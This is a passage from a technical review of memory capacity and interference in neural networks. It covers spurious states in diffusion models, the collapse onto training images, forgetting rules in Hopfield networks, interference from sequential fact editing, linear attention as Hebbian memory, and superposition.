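The slope of E is 2(x − Σ w ξ), so removing noise moves x downhill on E. If all the images have the same length, expanding the square shows that E is twice the energy Ramsauer and colleagues used for attention, with β = 1/σ², plus a constant. The diffusion model is then a dense associative memory whose patterns are the training images and whose temperature is the noise variance. Luca Ambrogioni had pointed out this correspondence earlier.

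The temperature falls as generation proceeds. Two training images a distance D apart share a single energy minimum, halfway between them, while σ is above D/2. Below D/2, each image has its own minimum. The shared minimum is stable but matches neither training image, and Pham and colleagues give it as their simplest example of a spurious state.

### Copies, then spurious images, then variety

Pham and colleagues predict three phases as the training set grows. A model trained on few images stores each one as an energy minimum and generates copies of them. Once the training set exceeds the model's capacity, some minima lie at images that are not in the training set. With still more data, the minima merge into a continuous low-energy surface, and the model generates a different image every time.

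The parallel with Hopfield's own network is loose, because that network already has spurious states well below capacity. Kalaj and colleagues studied a closer precedent, a network in which unseen combinations of shared features become stable once it has stored enough examples.

Pham and colleagues first tested a simple two-dimensional case, with training points scattered at random on a circle of radius 1. With infinitely many points and little noise, the energy at distance R from the centre is close to (R − 1)², so every point on the circle is a minimum. They trained small networks on 2, 9 and 1000 points. With 2 points, the minima lay at the training points. With 9, some minima lay where there was no training point, and with 1000, the generated points were spread along the circle.

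They drew these energies at a noise level of σ = 0.39, at which even the exact energy merges points less than 0.77 apart. Nine points on the circle are about 0.7 apart on average, so the spurious minima could come from the exact energy. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham's doctoral thesis, shows the same experiment at almost zero noise, where the exact energy has a separate minimum at every training point. Spurious minima still appear with nine points, so they must come from the network's imperfect fit.

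### Sorting images by their duplicates

Nobody can draw the energy landscape of a real image model, so Pham and colleagues looked for duplicates instead. A model should return to the bottom of a basin again and again, but should almost never land twice on the same point of a flat surface. They therefore classify a generated image as:

- memorised, if the training set contains a near-duplicate;
- spurious, if the training set does not contain one but the other generated images do;
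- generalised, if neither set contains one.

They applied this test to MNIST, CIFAR-10, the small pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of churches from LSUN. For each data set, they trained 38 models on between 2 images and the full set, and had each model generate four times as many images as it had trained on.

In all four data sets, the share of copies fell, the share of generalised images rose, and the share of spurious images peaked in between, as predicted. One spurious image showed an aeroplane with a large wing that its nearest training images lacked. Another showed a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in that model's training set had two sleeves or none.

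Spurious images were rare even at their peak (about 4% of the images generated for CIFAR-10), so the result depends on how close two images must be to count as duplicates. Pham and colleagues chose two distance thresholds by eye, one for each set. At every training-set size, they plotted the distances from each generated image to its nearest neighbours, looked for a gap between two peaks, and set the threshold there. They then inspected the five closest spurious images and lowered the threshold if these looked too much like copies. They concede that the gap may not be pronounced for Fashion-MNIST. For the smallest church models, one threshold varied tenfold across training-set sizes.

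A slightly altered copy just outside the threshold for memorised images would count as spurious if the model produced it twice. The thresholds also changed with the size of the training set, so some of the rise and fall in spurious states could reflect the choice of thresholds. The peak appeared in all four data sets, which is reassuring, but a stronger test would set the thresholds in advance and then check whether the peak still appears with different ones.

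The measured share of spurious images also depends on how many images are generated. If a basin attracts a fraction q of all generated images, an image from it has a duplicate among M others with probability of about 1 − e^(−qM). For a basin that attracts one image in 100,000, this probability is 21% with the roughly 23,000 images generated at the CIFAR-10 peak, and 37% with twice as many. The test therefore labels many images from small basins as generalised. When Pham and colleagues doubled the number of generated images, the spurious share at the peak rose from 4% to about 6%. They respond that the rise and fall kept the same shape. This supports the order of the phases, but the true share of spurious images remains unknown.

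### The crossing size was measured, not predicted

The theory does not predict how many training images a given network needs before it stops copying them and generates varied images. Pham and colleagues found these numbers by training models on progressively more images. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a simple prediction of each number. It is the number of uncompressed images that would fit in the network if it stored 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity Morris and colleagues measured in language models.

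| Data set | Parameters | Training images at the spurious peak | Estimate from 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrow network | 8.9 million | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 35.7 million | 5,900 | 5,200 |
| LSUN churches, narrow network | 27.4 million | 4,900 | 1,000 |
| LSUN churches, wide network | 109.7 million | 6,100 | 4,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.5 million | 7,700 | 14,100 |
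| MNIST | 24.5 million | just under 21,400 | 14,100 |

The estimates are off by up to a factor of five, some too high and some too low. The last two rows show that better constants would not fix this. Both data sets consist of greyscale images of the same size, and the networks were identical, yet the peaks differ by a factor of almost three. Any formula that uses only the numbers of parameters and pixels must give the same estimate for both. A usable formula would need some measure of how much the images have in common.

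Larger networks did copy more images before the change, as an associative memory should, but the peak rose more slowly than the number of parameters. Quadrupling the parameters raised it by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.25 for the churches. Extrapolating in proportion to the number of parameters, which works reasonably well for language models trained on random strings, would have greatly overestimated the increase.

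### Basins, curvature and Stable Diffusion

Pham and colleagues also tested for basins without relying on duplicates. They added noise to a generated image, had the model remove it, and found the largest amount of noise from which the model could still recover the image. Memorised images had the largest basins, followed by spurious images, and the basins of generalised images were close to zero. According to the thesis, the basins of memorised images shrink as the training set grows, until they are about as large as those of spurious images.

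This supports the claim that spurious images are stable states. The reported volumes exaggerate the differences, though, because they are measured in thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 numbers, so a basin with a 1% larger radius has about 10¹³ times the volume.

The curvature of the energy gives weaker evidence. Around an image at the bottom of a narrow basin, the energy should rise steeply in nearly every direction, while around one on a flat surface, it should barely change in many directions. For three of the data sets, memorised images generally had the highest curvature around the transition, followed by spurious and then generalised ones. For CIFAR-10, the curvatures of the three kinds overlapped heavily throughout the transition.

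That weakens the case for spurious states in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its training set is too large for the duplicate test, so Pham and colleagues picked a few prompts by hand and compared curvatures. Prompts that reproduced a training image had the highest curvature. Others repeatedly produced the same picture with small changes, such as a different pattern on a rug, and had intermediate curvature. Pham and colleagues call these only candidates for spurious states. A text prompt also restricts what the model can generate, which could make its outputs look alike even without a separate basin for each.

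Some spurious states in Hopfield networks are mixtures of stored patterns, which raises the question of whether the spurious images in diffusion models are blends of training images. Pham and colleagues reply that they claim only that a basin exists, and that how the image at its bottom is constructed depends on the network. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that the images are mixtures, but it is less specific, because a mixture would have a predictable overlap with each of its components.

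### When generation commits to one training image

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when a perfect denoiser begins to copy a training image. At first the noise hides everything about the image. When the noise variance has fallen to about the largest eigenvalue of the training images' covariance matrix, the emerging image takes on the features of a broad class, such as pandas or seashores, a transition they call speciation. Later, at the collapse, it converges to a single training image.

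A comparison of volumes gives the noise level at the collapse. Suppose for simplicity that the d numbers in an image are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1. The noisy versions of one training image fill a ball with a volume proportional to σᵈ, and the noisy versions of all possible images fill a region with a volume proportional to (1 + σ²)^(d/2). While the n balls are large enough to cover this region, the noisy training set looks just like noisy data in general, and nothing draws the image towards one training example. The collapse comes when they can no longer cover it, at nσᵈ = (1 + σ²)^(d/2), or

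σ² = 1/(n^(2/d) − 1).

For 2000 images of 3072 numbers each, this gives σ = 14, so the image that a perfect denoiser will copy is already determined when the noise is still 14 times as strong as the image. With 20,000 images, σ falls only to 12. Delaying the collapse until σ = 0.1 would take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ images. The pixels of real images are correlated, which lowers the noise level at the collapse. The general version of the rule uses the entropy of the noisy data in place of these volumes.

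The same result follows from the random energy model, with the other training images as the competing patterns. At the collapse, the softmax scores of these images have a standard deviation of about √(2 ln n), the threshold that Giorlandino and Goldt found for random attention scores.

To test the theory on real images, Biroli and colleagues trained diffusion models on 2000 images from ImageNet and on 200 from LSUN. They stopped generation at a chosen moment, made two copies of the half-finished image, and let each copy continue with its own random noise. If both ended at the same training image, the outcome was already fixed when they were copied, which meant that collapse had occurred. The predicted moment of collapse agreed well with the measured one, although the prediction used only the training data and no fitted constants. The training sets had to be small because, with more images,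 the networks could not reproduce the sharp features of the perfect denoiser. The test therefore shows when a memorising model's output becomes tied to one training image, but it does not address whether a model will memorise.

The theory also works for data made of discrete values, as Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, showed for lists of signs, where noise flips entries at random. For patterns of N fair coin flips, their condition for the collapse becomes

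(ln n)/N = I(1 − 2r),

where r is the fraction of flipped entries and I is the function that sets the basin size in an exponential dense memory. With 1000 patterns of 1000 signs, a perfect denoiser can identify the original pattern after noise has flipped up to 44% of its entries. Takahashi and colleagues tested the collapse on films described by 1128 yes-or-no tags, since it is hard to observe in strongly correlated data such as MNIST. A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), treats the random energy model as the natural reference for the collapse in both settings.

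### The assumption of a perfect fit

The collapse is a problem for the derivation of the spurious phase. Generation ends at almost zero noise, and at that noise level the exact energy has a separate minimum at every training image. A perfect denoiser therefore produces only copies of training images unless the training set is exponentially large. This means that both spurious and generalised images require a network that fits its data imperfectly.

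Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a network large enough, and trained for long enough, to fit the noisy training data perfectly. They argue that it was far from obvious that a prediction for such a network would hold for a finite one, and present their experiments as evidence that it does. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but they still have not derived the spurious phase for the finite networks in which it appears.

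The gap could be filled by also assuming that a trained network behaves like the exact energy at some smallest noise level σ₀, below which it cannot resolve detail. Training images closer together than 2σ₀ would then share a minimum. As the training set grows, its images have closer neighbours, so a few minima would merge first and nearly all of them later, which is the observed order. To predict the crossing size, one would have to calculate σ₀ from the architecture, the data and the length of training.

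### Longer training brings copying back

Memorisation depends strongly on the length of training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and checked for copies during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule avoids choosing a new distance threshold for each data set, although the one-third cutoff is a convention.

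A network with 4 million parameters began to generate good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began to copy training images after roughly 300 steps per training image, so copying would start at about 300,000 steps with 1000 images and about 3 million with 10,000. Between 100,000 steps and the start of copying, the model generates good new images even though it has enough parameters to memorise the training set. With fewer than about 330 images, copying starts before the model generates good images.

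Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the delay arises because the network first learns the smooth part of the denoiser, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and takes much longer to learn the sharp features around individual training images. With a larger training set, the network also sees each image less often in a given number of steps, but this does not explain the delay, which was still proportional to n when they used the whole training set at every step.

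They calculated the delay in a simplified model with normally distributed data, in which the network has one hidden layer and only the output weights are trained. The network's learning speed depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix, and they found these eigenvalues with the replica method. When the network has many more hidden units than training images, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups. Large eigenvalues, which do not depend on n, set how fast the network learns the true distribution. Much smaller ones set how fast it memorises, and the time this takes grows in proportion to n.

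Memorisation becomes impossible in this model once there are more training images than hidden units, even with unlimited training. At that threshold the network has one trainable weight for every number in the training set, the same ratio as at the limit of the pseudo-inverse rule. Nobody has calculated the corresponding limit for realistic networks. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the number of images needed to avoid copying at three training lengths, and it rose with each increase in length.

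The peaks that Pham and colleagues found therefore probably depend on training length and are not fixed capacities. They trained every CIFAR-10 model for 500,000 steps and every church model for 800,000, and longer training might have moved the peaks to larger training sets. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that copying starts after a time proportional to n divided by the width of the network. If the training length is fixed, doubling the width should then double the training-set size at which copying stops. In the table, doubling the width raised the peak by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10, close to this prediction, but by only 1.25 for the churches.

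The figure of 300 steps per image comes from one architecture trained by gradient descent with momentum, so it is not a general stopping rule. Most diffusion models use Adam, which produced the same two stages in far fewer steps in tests on artificial data. The networks also had at most 16 million parameters. Anyone who wants to stop training before copying begins can measure when it starts on a few small training sets and extrapolate in proportion to the number of training images.

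### Language diffusion models

Diffusion models can also generate text. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which noise replaces tokens with random ones and a transformer learns to restore the originals. Such a network need not have an energy function, so the derivation for images does not apply.

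Pham and colleagues start from training instead. The network learns to give each correct token a high probability based on the rest of the noisy text. In the simplest case, with units of ±1 and a single layer of weights, each training pattern x changes the weight between units i and j in proportion to

xᵢxⱼ(1 − tanh M),

where M is the margin by which the pattern satisfies unit i. This is Hebb's rule with a factor that reduces the effect of patterns the network already stores well. The factor is 1 at zero margin and 0.005 at a margin of 3, so learning concentrates on the least stable patterns. The result is the large margins that Gardner required, which give the patterns basins of attraction even though the weights are not symmetric.

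To see whether transformers behave similarly, Pham and colleagues trained 162 models in three sizes on between 0.01% and 100% of a standard collection of English sentences. They corrupted passages from the training data and from a separate test set, then measured how many of the changed tokens each model restored. Models trained on very little text restored training passages perfectly and failed on unseen ones. As the training set grew, the models restored fewer tokens in training passages and more in unseen ones, until the two rates were equal. Larger models needed more text to reach that point.

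The model's uncertainty about each token also reflected this change. It was close to zero for both training and generated text when the model was copying, and clearly above zero for both once the recovery rates had met. In between, it differed between the two kinds of text. A developer could therefore use this uncertainty to look for signs of memorisation, without a second model to judge the output.

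Pham and colleagues note that recovering an unseen passage well does not prove that the passage has a basin of attraction, because a model that predicts English well can often restore a missing word from its context. They argue that the basins may be flat, with many equally valid wordings at the bottom, and most of the wrong tokens did fit the sentence. Measuring such basins would require testing whether two wordings mean the same thing, which they leave for later work.

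The recovery rate measures what happens when generation starts near a training passage. In normal use, generation starts from pure noise and may never come near one, so the rate also doesn't measure how often a model leaks its training text. The experiments do not establish a spurious phase for text either, since that would require finding passages that the model generates repeatedly but that are not in its training data.

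## Predicting damage to old memories when new ones are added

The capacities given so far apply to a fixed set of items. A memory in regular use keeps receiving new items, so we also need to predict what happens to the old ones.

Under Hebb's rule the weights are a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The newest pattern therefore has no advantage over the oldest. All of them have the same signal and face noise of the same strength. Suppose a network of 1000 units stores one random pattern a day. At about day 138 the retrieval states vanish, and they vanish for every pattern, including the one stored that morning. (In a network this small, the collapse is spread over a range of loads.)

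### Weights that forget

*A memory which forgets* (Parisi, 1986) describes one of two remedies from that year, which keeps each connection weight between −A and A. Every new pattern adds or subtracts 1/√N, and a weight that would pass either bound stays at that bound. Hopfield's variant with whole-number weights from −3 to 3 works the same way.

Under a stream of random patterns, each weight takes a random walk between two walls. Storing a pattern shifts the walk by one step. The shift lasts until the weight next hits a wall, where the clipping wipes it out, so a pattern's remaining strength is the share of weights that have not hit a wall since the network stored it. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, gives this strength as

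Λ(x) = (8/π²) Σ (1/n²) e^(−n²π²x/8A²),

where the sum runs over odd n, and x is the pattern's age, counted in patterns stored since and divided by N.

A higher bound A on the weights makes patterns fade more slowly but also increases the noise. The weights become evenly spread between −A and A, which gives the noise a standard deviation of A/√3 before any feedback. According to Lepre's solution of the replica-symmetric equations, the best compromise is A = 0.35. The network then recalls its last 0.0405N patterns, or about 40 patterns in a network of 1000 units, with 1.5% of the entries wrong in the oldest of them. The network cannot recall any patterns when A is above 0.755.

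A hand calculation comes close to this result. Hebb's rule fails when the signal falls to about 2.7 times the one-step noise. For fairly recent patterns, Λ is close to 1 − √(2x/π)/A. Setting this equal to 2.7 × A/√3 and choosing A to maximise x gives x = (3π/32) × 0.138, or 0.041. The estimate is less accurate at the other end, where it predicts that recall stops at A = 0.64.

The noise is the same for patterns of every age, so old ones disappear only because their signal fades. Lepre's simulations, extrapolated to infinite network size, agreed with the predicted number of patterns, but small networks can exceed it. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, found about 0.05N patterns with 200 units, and a suitable amount of unlearning roughly tripled that number.

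These figures count patterns that are stable when the network starts in them. Repairing a damaged copy is harder because a pattern's basin of attraction shrinks exponentially with its age, as Marinari (2019) found in simulations in *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*. The oldest patterns that still count as stored may therefore be of little use to someone who has only a poor copy.

### What gradual forgetting costs

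The other remedy, from Jean-Pierre Nadal and colleagues, makes each pattern's contribution fade exponentially. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, solved it with the replica method. They scaled the weights so that the squared strengths of all the patterns add up to N. A pattern of age x then has strength

ε e^(−ε²x/2),

where ε sets the rate of fading. If ε is below 2.46, old patterns fade too slowly and the network is permanently overloaded. The best value is 4.1, at which their equations give a capacity of about 0.049N. Simulations gave 0.065N with 100 units and 0.059N, give or take 0.005N, with up to 320, so the measured values were moving in the right direction.

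A memory that forgets gradually holds less because its patterns have unequal strengths. The noise depends on the sum of the squared strengths. If that sum is fixed at N and recall requires a strength of at least s, at most N/s² patterns can be recalled, and only if each has exactly that strength and all others have none. Hebb's rule reaches this maximum if one stops adding patterns in time. With exponential fading, recent patterns are stronger than recall requires and old ones are too weak to recall, yet both add to the sum. Mézard and colleagues showed that, in the limit of nearly perfect recall, the best rate of fading gives 1/e of the maximum, or 37%. Applying that fraction to 0.138 gives 0.051, close to the full result.

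The loss of capacity can be larger in other models. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a capacity of about 0.18 for a network with gradual forgetting, compared with about 0.9 for a related model.

An initially empty network with ε = 4 can recall every pattern until it has stored 0.067N of them, after which the number it can recall falls to the long-run value of 0.049N. A test that stops early will therefore overestimate the long-run capacity. In a network of 1000 units at the best rate of fading, a pattern stored once survives about 49 new ones, but the same equations imply that it survives indefinitely if the network stores it again after every 109 new patterns.

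The network's output in place of a lost pattern varies. In the model of *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (2025), a network that starts from a pattern older than the age limit ends up in the most recently stored pattern, which a user could easily mistake for a successful recall.

For bounded and for fading weights, then, theory supplied both the growth law and a constant that simulations support.

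### Two things called catastrophic forgetting

In a Hopfield network, catastrophic forgetting means the collapse of recall at 0.138 patterns per neuron, when the network loses new patterns as well as old ones. In machine learning, the term usually means that a network learns a new task well but loses an earlier one. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that this is confusing, because overwriting old memories prevents the Hopfield collapse but is itself the problem in machine learning.

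Plotting recall against the age of the stored items distinguishes overloading from overwriting. Recall is low for items of all ages in an overloaded memory, but falls with age in a memory that overwrites itself. This test doesn't require a theory of the network, so it also works on large models.

### Editing facts in a language model

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact without retraining the model. Several methods do this by adding a low-rank term to a weight matrix in an MLP layer. In the simplest version, k is the layer's internal vector for the subject of the fact (its key), v is the output that would produce the new answer, and the matrix W becomes

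W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/|k|².

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. But for any other key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk)(k·k′)/|k|², which is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal.

Random keys with d entries have overlaps of about 1/√d. If the edits push in unrelated directions, T of them move an untouched fact by about √(T/d) times the size of one edit. With d = 1000, the shift is about 10% of one edit's size after 10 edits, 32% after 100 and 100% after 1000. If the edits push in the same direction, the damage grows in proportion to T. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found signs of this worse case in models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed a variety of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction.

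Garcia and colleagues compared four editing methods on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books. ROME adds one rank-one term per fact, and MEMIT computes a single update for many facts. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions not used by the keys of the facts to be preserved. The fourth method replaces the MLP layer with a new one trained on the complete revised list. The score below is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on edited facts, on rephrased questions about them, and on facts that should not have changed.

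| Method | Score, 2% of facts edited | Score, 10% edited | Edited facts correct, 10% edited | Other facts correct, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.550 | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.003 | 83.4% | 0.1% |

(The paper's introduction says that earlier methods fell to a score of about 30% when 10% of the facts were edited, which matches none of these results.)

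MEMIT and ROME have almost the same score at 10% for opposite reasons. ROME installed most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the others, whereas MEMIT protected the others but installed almost none of the new ones. The separate accuracies therefore matter when choosing between editing methods.

Limited capacity cannot explain the damage, because the replacement layer stored the whole revised set in the same number of weights. Each fact takes 14 bits, and together the facts take about 0.58 bits per weight. Weights that could store the whole set therefore existed, but the local updates did not find them. The comparison favours replacement in one respect, since the new layer needs a list of every fact the old one held, and no such list exists for a real language model.

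AlphaEdit would perfectly protect old memories if the preserved keys left some directions entirely unused. With about 14,700 preserved facts and a hidden layer 512 units wide, they almost certainly did not. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes a second problem in large models. The unused directions have to be estimated from a sample of keys, so every edit slightly disturbs old memories, and the damage accumulates. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1000 successive AlphaEdit edits, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

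The square-root law does not describe every case. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME repeatedly to language models that generate text by diffusion. After 100 edits, about 99% still worked. Accuracy on unrelated examples fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after 10. It then recovered slightly, to about 73% after 100, whereas random cross-talk would have kept growing.

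Comparing old edits with recent ones also gives mixed results. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made up to 250 edits in sequence, and accuracy had already dropped sharply by 50. It also compared the first quarter of the edits with the last quarter in one Qwen3-VL model. Methods that fine-tune the weights did considerably better on recent edits, so they were overwriting old ones. WISE, another editing method, did about equally badly on both, which looks more like overload. Two methods seemed stable as edits accumulated, but mainly because they left unrelated answers unchanged while their success on the edits themselves declined.

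Making many edits need not cause harm if the edits do not share weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes each edit into separate memory embeddings, which the model looks up when the relevant wording appears. The edits remained effective as their number grew to 5000.

For model editing, the theory mostly explains results after the fact. It identifies overlap between keys as the cause of the damage. But its law for how the damage grows holds only under assumptions that real edits often break, and the theory doesn't give the law's constant for a trained model.

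### Linear attention as a running sum

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which allows it to replace standard attention's growing list of keys and values with a single matrix of fixed size,

S = Σ v kᵀ.

Each token adds one term to S, and the model recalls by multiplying S by a query. This is Hebb's rule for a linear associative memory, applied while the model reads.

Suppose n keys of length 1 point in random directions in d dimensions. A query equal to one of them returns the right value plus cross-talk from the other n − 1, each weighted by an overlap of about 1/√d. If the values are also random and of equal length, the error is about √(n/d) times the size of the value. With d = 128, the error reaches half the size of the value at 32 tokens.

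Picking the right value from a list of M candidates (at least as many as there are dimensions) is top-1 recall, which is much easier. As in the earlier calculation for Hebb's rule, the strongest wrong score catches up with a typical correct one at about

n = d²/(2 ln M).

For d = 128 and 1000 candidates, this is about 1200 tokens. Exactly orthogonal keys produce no cross-talk, but there can be at most d of them.

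Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested such memories in 2021 by asking models to return the value paired with a key. Linear attention began making errors when the number of distinct keys approached the dimension of the key vectors, as expected if training makes the keys nearly orthogonal.

They also replaced the running sum with an update that corrects its own errors,

S → S + η(v − Sk)kᵀ,

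which is known as the delta rule. It first reads out what the memory currently returns for the key, then adds only the difference. With η = 1 and keys of length 1, this is the same operation as the rank-one edit above, performed at every token. It matters most when a key returns with a new value. The plain sum then gives the old and new values added together, while the delta rule replaces one with the other. In the tests with recurring keys, it clearly outperformed the sum.

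The correction has a cost that the 1986 results make familiar. With random keys, each update removes a fraction of about η/d of every older item, so an item's strength after a further updates is e^(−ηa/d). Repeating the budget argument with the best η gives

n = d²/(2e ln M),

again 37% of what the plain sum can hold. For d = 128 and 1000 candidates, the memory keeps roughly the last 440 tokens, with η near 0.15. The plain sum holds more if the context stops in time, but in a long enough context it loses everything.

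Theory gives both a growth law and a constant for random keys. In a trained model, the keys are neither random nor orthogonal, and the expected growth law depends on the task. Capacity grows roughly as d for accurate copying and as d² for choosing from a list.

### Features that share dimensions

Interference can also occur between the features a network uses to represent its input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a city. A layer with d units has only d orthogonal directions. To represent more than d features, a network can give them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

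There is a lower limit on the overlap. Take n directions of length 1 and write all their dot products in an n × n table. The table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the average squared overlap between different directions is at least

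(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1000 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.030. Random directions give 0.032, so arranging them carefully barely reduces the typical overlap. Garcia and colleagues use a similar bound to show that, for random embeddings, no memory with the same number of hidden features could have much less cross-talk than theirs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Every stored pattern in a Hopfield network adds noise to every recall, whereas a feature adds noise only when it is active. If s other features are active with equal strength, the squared error in reading one feature is about s/d, regardless of how many more the network could represent. Adding rarely used features therefore does almost no harm, provided that the directions of the old features do not change.

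The factor of 1/d may explain why language models improve steadily with size. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that when a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, its loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. They found this scaling in a small model with artificial features, and approximately in open language models. The theory gives the exponent of the scaling law but not its constant. Researchers had measured the improvement with size long before, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

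### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning resembles these cases. A gradient descent step on one example adds ηgkᵀ to a weight matrix, where k is the matrix's input and g is the direction in which its output should move to reduce the error. The output for an old input k′ then shifts by ηg(k·k′). As in model editing, the damage depends on how much the new inputs overlap with the old ones and on whether successive changes point in the same direction.

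This suggests, qualitatively, that new material should do the most harm when it resembles the old but calls for different answers. Mixing old examples into the new training data should limit the harm, as repetition does in a Hopfield network whose memories fade. Weight decay, however, only helps with overload. It keeps a Hebbian network from collapsing by making old patterns fade faster, whereas someone fine-tuning a model usually wants to preserve them.

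The calculation cannot give a numerical prediction for fine-tuning. It treats k′ as fixed, but fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the matrix receives altered versions of the old inputs. The error signal g also changes during training, and may vanish for examples the model already handles well. A figure such as 0.04N is derived for independent random patterns, each stored once at equal strength, and none of these conditions holds in a fine-tuning run.

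Measured losses vary accordingly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on new facts in five successive batches, using stories and questions that required reasoning. Accuracy on the earlier batches declined only modestly. By contrast, the vision-language study fine-tuned the last language layer on one edit after another, and accuracy fell to almost zero by the 250th. Both procedures update weights by gradient descent, and the theory of random patterns could not have predicted which would fail.
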